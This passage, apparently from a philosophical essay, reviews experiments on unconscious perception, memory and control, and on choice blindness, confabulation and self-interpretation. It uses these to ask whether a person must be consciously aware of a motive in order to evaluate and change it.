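Most of the people who chose cars after a puzzle, or worked harder after reading about achievement, had seen the facts or the words. If they failed to mention a motive, it may have been preconscious in Dehaene's sense, so that a good question would have brought it to mind. Masking gives experimenters a stricter test. They show a word or picture for a few hundredths of a second, then immediately put another image, the mask, in the same place. Often they show a mask beforehand too. People say they saw nothing, though they could usually read the word without the masks. According to the workspace theory, the mask cuts short the brain's first response to the word before feedback can amplify it. The participants are already looking at the right spot and trying to see, so paying more attention doesn't help.

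If a masked stimulus changes what people do, then some process can use it without global access. But masked stimuli are also faint and brief, so one that has no effect may just have been too weak. Their effects on behaviour usually disappear within about half a second, according to *Unconsciously Triggered Conflict Adaptation*. Masks also work better on some people than on others, and researchers who exclude participants who saw something risk the selection error that noisy awareness tests create.

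### Squeezing for an unseen coin

Pessiglione, Schmidt and colleagues (2007), in *How the Brain Translates Money into Force*, used masks to hide how much money was at stake. Eighteen people each lay in a brain scanner holding a grip. On each trial, a picture of a pound or a penny appeared between two masks for 17, 50 or 100 milliseconds. The participant then squeezed the grip to raise a column of fluid on a screen, and the higher it rose, the larger the share of the coin they could keep.

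People squeezed harder for pounds than for pennies at all three durations. At 50 and 100 milliseconds, pounds also caused larger increases in skin conductance and in activity in the ventral pallidum, a deep brain structure that helps turn expected rewards into action. Neither difference was significant at 17 milliseconds.

Participants said they saw almost nothing when the coins appeared for 50 milliseconds, but when they had to choose between "pound" and "penny", 12 of the 18 did better than guessing. At 17 milliseconds, nobody did, so the extra force at that duration is the most convincing result. The study was small, but Hinze, Uslu and colleagues (2021), in *The effect of subliminal incentives on goal-directed eye movements*, mention several others in which unseen rewards affected physical or mental performance.

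These participants knew they were squeezing for money and were unaware only of the amount, so the experiment is about adjusting effort to a goal they had consciously adopted. It supports the idea that a reward signal can drive effort without awareness, which Custers and Aarts needed for their account of goal priming. But adjusting effort to the size of a reward doesn't involve considering whether money is worth wanting.

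### Unseen instructions and stop signals

Psychologists use "cognitive control" for the processes that prepare for a task, hold back a response or redirect attention. Many assumed that these processes require consciousness. In 2007, Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham tested this by asking people to judge words by either sound or meaning, depending on a visible symbol. A masked symbol came just before the visible one, and sometimes it stood for the other task. When it did, people performed worse, and activity increased in brain areas used for that other task.

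The masked symbol might only have made the visible one harder to recognise. *Consciousness and cognitive control* describes how Uwe Mattler ruled this out in similar experiments, in which people judged either the pitch or the timbre of a tone. He used several different symbols for each task, and a masked symbol still helped when it stood for the right task. So an unseen cue can apparently prepare a whole task. However, Tal and Mudrik point out that in such studies, people had either already seen the cues consciously or also received a visible instruction. People had also consciously learned the tasks that the cue selected from.

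Simon van Gaal and colleagues reported that unseen signals to stop can trigger the brain processes that hold back a response. The effects are small. In *Unconscious response inhibition differences between table tennis athletes and non-athletes*, strongly masked "no-go" signals slowed 33 people's responses from about 356 to 367 milliseconds, but did not make them withhold the response significantly more often. The table tennis players slowed more than the non-athletes, perhaps because they practice reacting to fast signals.

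The experiment in *The Flexible Nature of Unconscious Cognition* changed the symbols' meaning from trial to trial, which made it less likely that such results come only from a learned link between a symbol and stopping, without any flexible control. Masked no-go symbols still slowed people's responses, and helped them hold back when the visible target was also a no-go signal. People can therefore apply a rule to an unseen symbol moments after learning the rule. Still, *A Cue from the Unconscious* notes that visible cues have distinctly larger effects than masked ones, at least on where people direct their attention.

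Control can also carry over from one trial to the next. After seeing an arrow that points the wrong way, people are usually less affected by the next misleading arrow. Wilfried Kunde found this adjustment only when people had seen the first arrow, but van Gaal's team later found it after unseen arrows too. If van Gaal's team is right, the brain can detect a conflict and increase control without the person knowing there was one. But this conflict is between two key presses, so it is very different from a conflict between admiration and friendship.

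### Keeping an unseen item in mind

Judging a motive also involves holding it in mind. In 2011, David Soto and colleagues ran four experiments to test whether people can hold in mind something they haven't seen. They asked people to remember a masked patch of stripes, then showed them a visible patch, in some experiments five seconds later. People compared the angles of the two patches and rated how well they had seen the first. When they gave the lowest rating, their comparisons were still more accurate than chance, even if a distracting image had appeared between the patches.

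*Working Memory and Consciousness* describes a dispute over whether this was working memory, which people use to keep a phone number in mind. One critic argues that working memory begins to fade after about four seconds, so the lack of decline at five seconds indicates a more fragile visual store. But distractors should disrupt a fragile store. A more serious worry is that people guess the angle as soon as the patch disappears, then consciously remember their guess.

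*A theory of working memory without consciousness or sustained activity* reports an experiment that bears on whether people remember an unseen target's position by consciously rehearsing a guess. Twenty-one people had to remember either one digit or five while remembering where a masked target had appeared. They chose the exact position 77.8% of the time when they had seen the target and 25.6% when they said they had not, compared with 5% for guessing. Remembering five digits should have interfered with rehearsing a guess, but performance on unseen targets held up. The experiment relied on people's own ratings of whether they had seen the target, so a cautious person may have glimpsed it and reported seeing nothing.

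The proposed explanation is that the target temporarily changes the connections between neurons, and that these changes can preserve its position without continuous activity. This kind of memory can apparently hold more than one item. In *Temporal-order information can be maintained in non-conscious working memory* (Trübutschek, Marti and Dehaene, 2019), 38 people tried to remember two flashed positions and their order for 2.5 seconds, and they retained some of this information even when they reported seeing nothing.

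In a second study published in 2019, Darinka Trübutschek and colleagues tested whether people could use the stored information by asking them to mentally rotate the remembered position before reporting it. People did this better than chance with unseen targets, but their brain activity during the task looked like that of people working with consciously remembered positions. They had probably turned the unconscious trace into a conscious guess and rotated the guess. If so, researchers who looked only at the answers would have wrongly attributed the rotation to unconscious memory.

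Memory for unseen targets also seems to depend on where people are already attending. In *No Selective Attentional Shift despite Prefrontal Activation during a Working-Memory Task* (2025), a cue showed people where to expect a target. They remembered unseen targets that appeared there, but did no better than guessing for those that appeared elsewhere. Parts of the prefrontal cortex were active for unseen targets in the expected place, so prefrontal activity alone is poor evidence that someone can use information flexibly.

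### Noticing mistakes

Reflective agency also needs self-monitoring, and Lucie Charles and colleagues (2013) studied a simple kind. They asked people to decide quickly whether a masked digit was larger or smaller than 5, then to say whether they had seen it and whether they had answered correctly. When people had seen the digit, their mistakes produced a brain signal called the error-related negativity about a tenth of a second later. When they had not seen the digit, this signal was missing, yet they still judged better than chance whether they had made a mistake.

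Charles and colleagues suggest that people monitor themselves in two ways. People who see the digit can compare the answer they gave with the one they meant to give. If they don't see it, they don't know which answer they meant to give, but their brains can still estimate how reliable the response was. That estimate affects their judgment, but they can't learn from it what went wrong.

In tasks with visible stimuli, other researchers have found the error signal even when people do not notice their mistakes. *A Comprehension- or a Production-Based Monitor?* takes this as evidence of an unconscious monitor, while accepting that the signal may be larger for mistakes people notice. Shalgi and Deouell (2013), in *Is there any electrophysiological evidence for subliminal error processing?*, suspect that people often say they made no mistake when they are unsure. When they had people bet on their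 answers, they found no error signal for mistakes that people had confidently bet were correct. This makes the signal weak evidence of unconscious monitoring, but it doesn't undermine the better-than-chance judgments that Charles's team found.

People may even correct some mistakes without noticing. *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks* mentions evidence that people redirect misplaced eye movements with no memory of the mistake or the correction. This kind of monitoring compares an action with the person's current goal. If an employee is polishing a report to impress her manager, her brain might detect a typing error, which helps her pursue admiration but doesn't help her question whether to pursue it.

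### Learning from one's own brain activity

Cortese, Lau and Kawato (2020), in *Unconscious reinforcement learning of hidden brain states supported by confidence*, used a pattern in people's own brain activity, which is even less noticeable than a masked picture. Eighteen people in a scanner watched randomly moving dots, said which way the dots seemed to move, rated their confidence from 1 to 4, and chose option A or B for a chance of winning 30 yen. Unknown to them, a computer had classified their brain activity from just before the dots appeared as more like seeing leftward or rightward motion. That classification determined which option paid off 80% of the time and which paid off 20%.

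In the second session, people chose the better option 53.9% of the time, significantly above chance. Over about 134 trials, that would earn them roughly three more rewards than guessing. In the third session, the dots began to move in the direction the computer had detected. Sixteen of the 18 people then worked out the rule, and the rate of better choices rose to 71%.

Confidence seems to have been linked to this learning. By the second session, people chose better when they felt more confident about the dots. Those whose confidence had more closely matched their accuracy in a test a week earlier also tended to start from a higher level (a correlation of 0.56). Cortese and colleagues think confidence may help the brain find which of its many patterns matter, but they acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that confidence might only reflect learning that has already happened.

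This is some evidence that people can learn from an internal state they know nothing about. It isn't clear evidence of unconscious self-monitoring, because participants were aware of their confidence and rated it on every trial, even though they were unaware of the state it tracked.

### Comparing, and then doing something else

Comparison is one of the best-supported abilities people have with unseen stimuli. In 1998, Dehaene and colleagues asked people whether visible numbers were larger or smaller than 5. People answered faster and more accurately when a masked number shown beforehand was on the same side of 5 as the visible one. *The Flexibility of Nonconsciously Deployed Cognitive Processes* calls this effect very robust and says many laboratories have found it. *Unconscious Integration of Categorical Relationship of Two Subliminal Numbers* (2024) reports that people can even combine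 information about whether each of two unseen numbers is larger or smaller than 5.

On Dehaene's interpretation, the instructions lead people to consciously prepare a comparison, choosing the standard, 5, and the question to ask. They then apply this comparison unconsciously to the unseen, masked number.

Jérôme Sackur and Dehaene (2009) asked whether people could also chain two operations. Participants had to add 2 to a digit or subtract 2 from it, then compare the result with 5. If the digit is 4 and the task is to add, the right answer is "larger", because the result is 6, but someone who skips the addition and compares the 4 will answer "smaller". With masked digits, people could do either operation alone better than chance, but they could not chain them. Chaining was imperfect even with visible digits, because people began comparing the original digit before they had finished the addition.

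This failure has an explanation that doesn't involve consciousness. Suppose that with a faint digit each operation comes out right 60% of the time, that each can go wrong in only one way, and that two errors cancel out. The chain will then give the right answer this often:

0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52

A researcher would need about 200 trials for an 80% chance of distinguishing 60% accuracy from guessing, but about 4,900 trials for 52%. So people might seem unable to chain two weak operations when they can do it, but only unreliably. Researchers could test this with visible but blurred digits, matched so that each single operation is as accurate as with masked digits. If people could chain operations on the blurred digits but not on the masked ones, the faintness of the masked digits would not explain the failure.

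Tal and Mudrik tried to replicate François Ric and Dominique Muller's finding that people can add digits unconsciously. They flashed the word "add" or "feel" for 30 milliseconds, then two digits for 20 milliseconds, and 1.2 seconds later showed a visible number or letter. If people had added the digits, they should have been quicker to recognise the sum as a number, but only after "add". In the first experiment, Tal and Mudrik set the contrast for each of the 126 participants as high as possible while keeping the words and digits invisible. The result favoured no effect, with a Bayes factor of about 7.

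The second experiment, with another 126 people, followed the original method more closely but hid the stimuli less well. On trials where people said they saw nothing, they could still pick the right instruction 58% of the time. Even so, there was no sign of addition, and the Bayes factor for "no effect" was about 6.5. Tal and Mudrik can't tell which step failed, since people had to read the instruction, hold it in mind, combine it with the digits and keep the answer ready for more than a second.

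The evidence is more mixed for a better-known claim, that people can do arithmetic on sums they do not see. Asael Sklar, Hassin and colleagues (2012) used continuous flash suppression, in which rapidly changing patterns shown to one eye hide a picture shown to the other eye for seconds. They presented sums such as "9 − 3 − 4 =" for up to two seconds and found that people then named the answer faster than other numbers. They found this effect for subtraction but not for addition of three numbers, which is odd because addition is easier.

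A replication with 94 people by Andrew Karpinski and colleagues at first seemed to show the opposite, unconscious addition but not subtraction. According to Retraction Watch's *Can we do math unconsciously?* (2017), Pieter Moors and Guido Hesselmann then asked for both sets of data. Karpinski's team had made a coding error. Once they corrected it, neither effect remained, and the journal retracted the paper. But FORRT's *Reading and doing arithmetic nonconsciously* lists a 2018 version by Karpinski's team as a successful replication, with a weak effect for subtraction.

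There are other reasons to doubt Sklar's findings. When people have a number in mind, they usually respond a little faster to nearby numbers as well, but Sklar's data showed no such pattern. *Regressive research* points out that only three of the nine experiments in Sklar's paper tested awareness objectively. In a study of number priming with the same suppression technique, Handschack and colleagues concluded that only a picture's basic visual features survive suppression, in which case the brain could hardly subtract 3 from a suppressed 9, because it couldn't extract the number's meaning.

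### Can the unconscious do everything?

In *Yes It Can*, Hassin (2013) argued that unconscious processes can perform every fundamental high-level function that conscious processes can. Consciousness can handle little at once and may have evolved late, so he doubted that the mind's most important functions would depend on it. To test any supposed exception, he proposed breaking the mental operation into basic functions and testing those under conditions that allow them to happen unconsciously.

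Hesselmann and Moors (2015), in *Definitely maybe*, replied that Hassin had reviewed only favourable evidence, citing the unconscious thought advantage without mentioning its critics. He had also relied on his own research on national flags, and a large replication project later failed to find that a small American flag made people more conservative. Hesselmann and Moors objected that social psychologists had shifted from studying people unaware of a stimulus to studying people unaware of its influence. They thought Hassin expected too much of flash suppression, which greatly reduces how strongly the brain's earliest visual areas respond to a picture.

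In a commentary with the same title, Goldstein and Hassin (2017) accepted that the review had been selective but pointed out that their critics had not challenged any of the studies of unconscious control. That is a fair reply, and those studies remain the best part of Hassin's case. Some of the other evidence has since weakened. For example, Tal and Mudrik mention that Mudrik's group could not replicate her earlier finding that people unconsciously relate objects to the scenes around them.

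Goldstein and Hassin's best argument is that even if people never perform some function without consciousness, consciousness may not be what makes it possible. For years, researchers compared brief invisible stimuli with longer visible ones, so they may have credited consciousness with effects of duration. The same problem affects the finding that people fail to chain operations on masked digits.

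Hassin's method of testing can miss failures to combine basic functions, and this flaw matters more for motives. Sackur and Dehaene's participants could add or compare without seeing the digit, so both functions pass his test. They failed only when they had to add and then compare the result. Someone who tested the steps separately would have wrongly concluded that people could do the whole task unconsciously.

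### What judging a motive would take

When the employee judges her wish for admiration, she has to notice that it is at work, keep it in mind, compare it with how she wants to live, and use the verdict to change what she does. The evidence that each ingredient can run without access varies a good deal:

| Ingredient | Best evidence with unseen stimuli | How good it is |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monitoring | People judge better than chance whether they made a mistake | Fair for mistakes in a task, but nobody has tested motives |
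| Holding | People remember a position or an angle for several seconds | Fairly good for storage, poor for working with what is stored |
| Comparing | People compare a number with 5 | Good when they have consciously chosen the standard |
| Chaining | Weak and inconsistent results for unseen arithmetic | Poor |

In nearly all these experiments, participants had consciously taken on the task, and the hidden stimulus affected how they carried it out. The conscious task can also determine how much the brain processes a stimulus. *Task cue transparency shapes cognitive and visual demands in task preparation* reviews studies in which working on the meaning of words strengthened the effect of later masked words. So a defender of unconscious evaluation also has to explain what would prompt the brain to judge a motive.

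Perhaps an earlier conscious decision could let someone control a motive without noticing it. Suppose the employee resolves in January to stop showing off. In March, as she agrees to another late meeting, her brain might detect the wish for admiration, compare it with her resolution and weaken the wish without her noticing. This would resemble comparing unseen numbers with 5, and these experiments do not rule it out. But she would be applying a judgment she had already made when she was aware of the motive.

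Judging the wish for the first time is harder. Her brain would have to recognise what the late evenings had in common, relate that to values it had never compared with the wish, and use the result of each step in the next. Evidence of unconscious processing is weakest for these operations. But failures with faint digits support the access requirement only weakly, and masking can't provide a fairer test because a stimulus strong enough for that test would usually be visible.

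## What conscious reflection adds to changing one's motives

Unconscious processes seem to be poor at the harder steps in judging a motive, at least in the laboratory. Even if conscious reflection is good at them, it may do less than it appears to. Suppose the employee's wish for admiration has been fading for months because a new manager takes no interest in long hours. One evening she thinks, "I only do this to be admired, and that's a poor reason", and goes home. She had access to her motive, judged it and stopped working late, but she would have stopped that week anyway.

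In this version, her reflection was only an account of a change that had other causes. In the original story, it caused the change, because without it she would still be at her desk. It could also have acted as a check. The wish may have been fading by itself, and she let it go because that suited her values, but she would have resisted if she had noticed herself losing interest in her friends. The access requirement matters in practice only if reflection sometimes causes or checks a change in motives. The best-known experiments on how people explain themselves are about their accounts, which were often inaccurate.

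### Explaining a choice one did not make

In 1977 Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, whose experiment with identical stockings Newell and Shanks dispute, argued from such studies that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments. They said that people asked for a reason give one that sounds plausible, and that outsiders who have only heard about the situation often give the same one. Hall, Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*, call the 1977 article perhaps the most cited in the recent history of consciousness studies, but say that no research programme was continuing its work. Part of the difficulty is that the experiments compared groups. If people choose the right-hand stockings more often than chance, position must have swayed some of them, but nobody can tell which ones gave a false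 explanation.

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter gave participants the photograph they had chosen and asked them to explain why. On three of these trials, he used a card trick to secretly give them the other photograph instead.

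People noticed the switch at once on only 13% of the 354 switched trials. Even including suspicions they mentioned afterwards, they detected at most 26% of the switches. They noticed somewhat more often when they could take as long as they liked to choose, but no more often when the two faces looked less alike.

On the other trials, people explained why they had chosen a face they had rejected. Some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen the blonde. Psychologists call this confabulation, which means sincerely giving an explanation that one has unknowingly made up. Other explanations still fitted the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said he had chosen her because she smiled. Three raters who did not know which trials were switched found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations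 of real and switched choices.

This result shows that a fluent and confident explanation is poor evidence that a person knows why she chose. It doesn't justify the more radical reading that Johansson and colleagues mention, on which confabulation is normal and truthful explanation needs proof. If shopkeepers can't tell a good forgery from a real banknote, they should stop trusting their eyes, but it doesn't follow that most of their banknotes are forged. The experiment also concerns quick choices between strangers' faces, for which many people may have had no particular reason.

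Some researchers doubt that people were fooled at all. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025) describes two experiments, with 64 people in total, in which a computer switched photographs and a camera measured people's pupils. Their pupils widened more on switched trials whether or not they reported a switch. The paper concludes that people notice the switches but often don't mention them. In *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness*, Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues (2025) found that people reported more switches when the experimenter seemed unreliable, so what people say depends partly on the experimenter.

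Wider pupils, however, show only that some process in the brain registered the mismatch, not that the person could have mentioned it or reasoned about it. The same is true of skin conductance in studies of hidden goal conflict. The researchers also asked people in the pupil experiments whether they had kept quiet, but only after telling them about the switches, when it is tempting to believe one knew all along. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews after the original experiment had confirmed that participants were not just afraid to speak up. Some people probably do keep quiet, but people's later behavior in another of the Swedish experiments suggests that many were fooled.

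### When the explanation changes the preference

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2013), in *Choice Blindness and Preference Change*, used the same trick with 40 people, then showed them all the pairs again and asked them to choose once more, this time without any switching. When the experimenter had not switched the photographs, people chose the same face again 93.3% of the time. After a switch, they returned to their original choice only 56.6% of the time. The difference was larger when they had not noticed the switch:

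| First round | Chose their original face again |
| --- | --- |
| No switch | 93.3% |
| Switch, which the person noticed | 82.5% |
| Switch, which the person did not notice | 43.8% |

Politeness can't easily explain this, since someone who had seen through the trick could have chosen her favourite the second time. Indifference can't easily explain it either. People changed their minds about 6.7% of unswitched pairs, so we would expect about 8 changes among the 120 switched pairs, but there were 52, and 45 of those followed switches that nobody had noticed. The 6.7% rate may be a little low, because explaining a real choice probably strengthens it. At the end, people rated the faces one at a time, and the faces they had originally rejected still scored higher if the experimenter had passed them off as their choice.

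The card trick also avoids an old problem with research on how choosing affects preferences. For decades, psychologists had people rate things, choose between two of them and rate them again, and found that people rated the chosen thing higher the second time. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that the same pattern appears even when people give both ratings before choosing, when the choice can't have caused it. Ratings measure preferences only roughly, and a later choice reveals some of what the first rating missed. With the card trick, the experimenter determines which face people believe they chose. In a 2021 meta-analysis of studies that avoid the problem in other ways, Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman concluded that choices change preferences as well as reflecting them.

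Everyone in the 2013 experiment explained the switched choices, so their preferences might have changed either because they explained a choice or just because they believed they had made it. Thomas Strandberg and colleagues separated these possibilities in 2018 by secretly altering people's answers to political questions. Some participants only had to confirm their answers, while others also had to give arguments for them. People corrected about half of the altered answers. A week later, both groups' opinions had moved towards the altered answers, but considerably further among people who had given arguments. The team found the same pattern in a second experiment.

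Explaining one's motives can also change them. Suppose the employee tells a friend, sincerely but wrongly, that she stays late because the project needs her. Defending this explanation may lead her to care more about the project. She would then have changed her motives by consciously thinking about them, without examining the motive that actually kept her at work.

It is unclear how far this extends to convictions people act on. In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered voters' survey answers during a Swedish election campaign to favour the opposing side. Voters detected at most 22% of the changes, and many then became more open to voting for the other coalition. In *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017) found no change in voting intentions in Argentina. Participants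 were also less confident about altered answers, even when they had not noticed the change. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made voters see themselves as more open to competing candidates, "at least momentarily", and suggests that they inferred their reasons from the answers they thought they had given.

### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers (2011) has built a general theory of self-knowledge on findings like these. In *Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive*, he argues that people learn about their own beliefs, decisions and intentions in the same way as they learn about other people's, by interpreting evidence. They have some extra evidence in their own case, such as inner speech and mental images. But someone who hears themselves think "fees should stay low" still has to work out which belief lies behind the words, just as they would if a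 friend had said it. People interpret so quickly, and question their interpretations so rarely, that they feel they are seeing their thoughts directly.

Carruthers's main illustration is a kind of experiment in which students write an essay defending something they oppose, such as higher tuition fees. According to Carruthers, students who believe they freely chose to write it then report less opposition to higher fees, while students who think they had no choice do not. He argues that the first group feel bad about having freely done something harmful, and give whichever answer makes them feel better. If they are first asked how important the issue is, they play down its importance and leave their opinion of the fees unchanged. Carruthers thinks people with direct access to their own beliefs would notice they were lying, and would feel worse.

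This evidence has become weaker since Carruthers wrote. David Vaidis and colleagues (2024) repeated a classic version of the experiment with 4,898 people in 39 laboratories. People who wrote against their own view changed their stated attitude more than people who wrote a neutral essay, but whether they believed they had a choice made no significant difference. Carruthers's explanation requires that belief to make a difference. The students may instead have persuaded themselves with their own arguments and then accurately reported a new opinion.

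Carruthers has other evidence, including choice blindness. Hurlburt (2009), in *Unsymbolized Thinking, Sensory Awareness, and Mindreading*, also thinks the theory gets some support from his research, in which people describe samples of their everyday experience. A philosophical difficulty is that inner speech is evidence of what someone believes only if it usually matches her beliefs, and it is hard to see how she could check this without some other access to them. Carruthers could reply that people rely on the connection without having checked it, just as children trust their eyes before they know anything about vision.

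Carruthers concludes that there is no conscious agency. On his view, a decision should directly settle what a person will do. When the employee says to herself, "I'll leave at six from now on", her words don't do this. They affect when she leaves only if she believes she has made a decision and wants to be someone who keeps to her decisions, and all of that happens outside consciousness. King and Carruthers (2012), in *Moral Responsibility and Consciousness*, therefore propose that theories of responsibility should avoid assuming that conscious attitudes exist.

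Levy replied that even if people lack direct access to their attitudes, they reliably come to know what those attitudes are, and this knowledge changes how they behave. He thinks it doesn't matter how they acquire it. *Conscious Propositional Attitudes and Moral Responsibility* (2014) finds this reply unsatisfactory and instead ties responsibility to consciously deciding. On this view, a person can consciously decide even if the decision itself is never conscious, much as she could consciously work through a sum whose answer her brain computes unconsciously.

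Levy's reply is largely enough for the access requirement. If Carruthers is right, the employee's wish for admiration never enters the workspace, only a sentence or feeling from which she can tell that she has it. She can still compare that information with her other values, but it has to be accurate. If she wrongly believes she stays late for the sake of the project, she may evaluate that motive with great care and leave the real one untouched.

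Self-interpretation can be accurate. Baars (2009), in *Is feeling pain just mindreading?*, compares self-knowledge to a well-supported scientific theory, which people also construct and which can be right. A review of Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews likewise points out that people might interpret themselves and still know their own minds better than anyone else does. It adds that Carruthers makes an exception for current feelings of wanting and liking, which he thinks people can know without interpretation.

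This exception helps the employee less than one might hope. She may know directly that she feels pleased when her manager walks past, or that she wants him to stop and say something. But to judge her motive for working late, she also has to know that this desire causes her to stay, which a feeling can't establish. She would do better to notice, as a colleague would, that she always leaves on time when the manager is away.

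### The regress argument

One might think that an action is rational only if the person has deliberated about it. Nomy Arpaly, who used Huckleberry Finn to argue that people can act well for reasons they don't recognise, and Timothy Schroeder argue that this can't be right:

1. Suppose that nobody acts for a reason unless she has first deliberated about whether to act.
2. Deliberating is itself something people do, and they do it for reasons.
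3. So before deliberating, a person must deliberate about whether to deliberate.
4. She must also deliberate before doing that, and so on without end.
5. Nobody can complete an endless series, so nobody could ever act for a reason.
6. People do act for reasons, so the supposition is false.

It seems better to accept the conclusion and treat deliberation as a tool than to deny the second step, which is the obvious one to deny. People use deliberation to respond better to reasons, and they need some ability to respond to reasons before they can use it. Someone who denies the second step could say that deliberation simply happens to people, as when a worry comes to mind on the way home, but then it is hard to see how deliberation could be what makes actions rational. If the worry and the thoughts that followed it came for no good reason, the resulting action would be no more rational than they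 were.

This argument doesn't refute the access requirement, which applies only to the motive a person is evaluating. The employee had to be aware of her wish for admiration, but not of whatever moved her to think about it, which may have been a wish to be honest with herself or just irritation at another late train. If she later evaluated that second motive, she would need to be aware of it then.

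People may be able to evaluate their motives unconsciously, but the argument doesn't show that they can. Even if people must be able to respond to some reasons without deliberating, it doesn't follow that they can respond in this way to reasons against their own motives. Similarly, someone must have made the first tool without using tools, but this doesn't show that a person could make a watch with her bare hands.

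The regress does limit what reflection can achieve. The employee judged her wish by how she wanted to spend her evenings and what she thought of people who show off, without examining those standards. She could examine them later, but only by relying on other standards. So a person can evaluate any of her motives, but never all of them at once. Unconscious processes will also always have some influence on her judgment, because they bring some considerations to mind and leave out others.

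### Does reflection inherit the faults it should correct?

Hilary Kornblith makes a less abstract complaint in *On Reflection* (2012). Philosophers often recommend reflection as a remedy for beliefs and desires that people have picked up uncritically. Kornblith thinks it can't be the remedy they want, because reflection is one more psychological process, with faults of its own. His argument runs roughly as follows:

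1. People's unreflective beliefs and desires sometimes come from unreliable processes, so it seems unwise to trust them before reflecting on them.
2. Reflection produces more beliefs, such as "I stay late for a good reason".
3. If a belief needs checking just because nobody has reflected on it, these new beliefs need checking too, and so on without end.
4. The checking could stop at reflection if people were especially reliable when they reflect, but that would need evidence.
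5. The evidence suggests that people often reflect badly, and find reasons for what they already believe or want.
6. So reflection has no special authority over the beliefs and desires that people reflect on.

The police chief experiment fits the fifth step well. People who looked for their reasons found respectable ones, and were presumably more confident afterwards. A person who reflects like this is in one way worse off than someone who never reflects, because she now believes she has checked her reasons.

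Conscious reflection can be a useful check on motives even if it has no special authority. A tired proofreader misses many errors but usually still improves a manuscript, provided that he doesn't miss exactly the errors the author missed and doesn't wrongly change too much that was right. Suppose someone has 100 motives, of which 20 conflict with her own values. When she reflects, she recognises half of those 20, but she also wrongly condemns one in ten of the other 80. She is then right about 82 motives, 10 that conflict with her values and 72 that don't, compared with 80 if she had kept them all without reflecting.

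She gains little from so much reflection. Now suppose that she reflects only when something seems wrong, for example when a friend makes a pointed remark, so that half of the motives she examines conflict with her values. Out of 100 such motives, she recognises 25 of the 50 bad ones and keeps 45 of the 50 good ones. She is right about 70, compared with 50 if she had left them alone. She gains more than before, although she is no better at reflecting, because a larger share of the motives she examines are bad.

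This advantage disappears if a person's errors when reflecting come from the same source as the bad motive. The employee's wish for admiration might itself make her reluctant to see that she is showing off. Outside evidence can help. She could write down for a month when she stayed late and who was in the office, and a pattern in those notes would not depend on how she prefers to see herself. Conscious access matters because it lets her bring those notes, a friend's remark and her own values to bear on the same motive.

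Kornblith's argument, like the experiments on confabulation, mainly counts against the idea that access is enough for evaluating a motive well. The access requirement is only the claim that access is necessary. It could be true even if most people misused their access most of the time, though they would then revise their motives through reflection less often than they suppose.

### Evidence that conscious thought changes what people do

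In 2011, Roy Baumeister, E. J. Masicampo and Kathleen Vohs reviewed the evidence that conscious thoughts cause behaviour. They included only experiments that randomly assigned people to think about something or not, then measured what they did. People had, for example, mentally rehearsed a skill, imagined a future event, made a plan or taken someone else's point of view. Random assignment rules out the possibility that people who were going to act differently anyway also happened to think differently. They concluded that conscious thought clearly affects behaviour, although often indirectly and after a delay, and with help from unconscious processes. They thought it especially useful for helping people take the past, the future and other people's ideas into account when deciding what to do now.

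This is a good reason to reject the view that conscious thought has no effect on behavior, but it is weaker evidence that consciousness itself produces the effect. Someone who spends five minutes imagining tomorrow's exam also processes a great deal about it unconsciously, and the experiments rarely separate the two. The review also predates most large replication projects, so some of the findings it covers may be less secure than they looked.

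The largest body of evidence concerns if-then plans, which psychologists call implementation intentions. An ordinary intention is "I want to leave work earlier," while an if-then plan is "If it is six o'clock, then I will shut my laptop." Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) explain that with such a plan, a particular cue controls the start of the action. The person thinks consciously once, and afterwards seeing the clock prompts the action.

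An earlier meta-analysis of 94 studies found an average effect of *d* = 0.65. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, a much larger one by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, published in 2024, gives lower figures:

| Estimate from 642 tests | Average *d* |
| --- | --- |
| All outcomes, including thoughts and feelings | 0.36 |
| Behaviour only | 0.27 |
| All outcomes, corrected for publication bias by trim and fill | 0.35 |
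| All outcomes, corrected by a robust Bayesian method | 0.15 |

An effect of 0.27 means that about 61% of planners did better than the average person without a plan. With an effect of 0.15, the figure is 56%. The two corrected estimates differ considerably, but the 95% interval for the lower one runs from 0.08 to 0.22, so even that estimate leaves a small benefit. Goal priming has done much worse in independent replications.

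These plans support the possibility, left open by the experiments with unseen stimuli, that a conscious decision in January could control a motive in March without further thought. If the employee has judged her wish for admiration a poor reason to stay, an if-then plan may help her act on that judgment at six on a busy Tuesday. But planning helps her pursue a goal she already has, and she might leave at six every evening while still wanting admiration as much as before. Sheeran and colleagues found that plans had larger effects in people who were already highly motivated to pursue the goal, which suggests that plans help people act on their motives but do little to change them.

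Gabriele Oettingen's technique of mental contrasting comes closer to changing a goal. A student who is new in town imagines having good friends there, then thinks about what stands in the way, such as her reluctance to approach people. The contrast should make her try harder if she expects to succeed, and help her let the goal go if she doesn't. Letting it go in this way would be a conscious version of the fourth capacity, dropping or devaluing a goal.

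In 2012, Andreas Kappes and colleagues reported that mental contrasting works by linking the obstacle, in people's minds, with the action that would overcome it. *Mental contrasting instigates goal pursuit by linking obstacles of reality*, an entry in FORRT's atlas, lists one replication, a failed attempt by Marina Milyavskaya and colleagues in 2026. The failure concerns people with low expectations, whom mental contrasting should have helped to give up a goal. Those who used the technique did not differ significantly from those who had thought about something irrelevant (*p* = 0.339).

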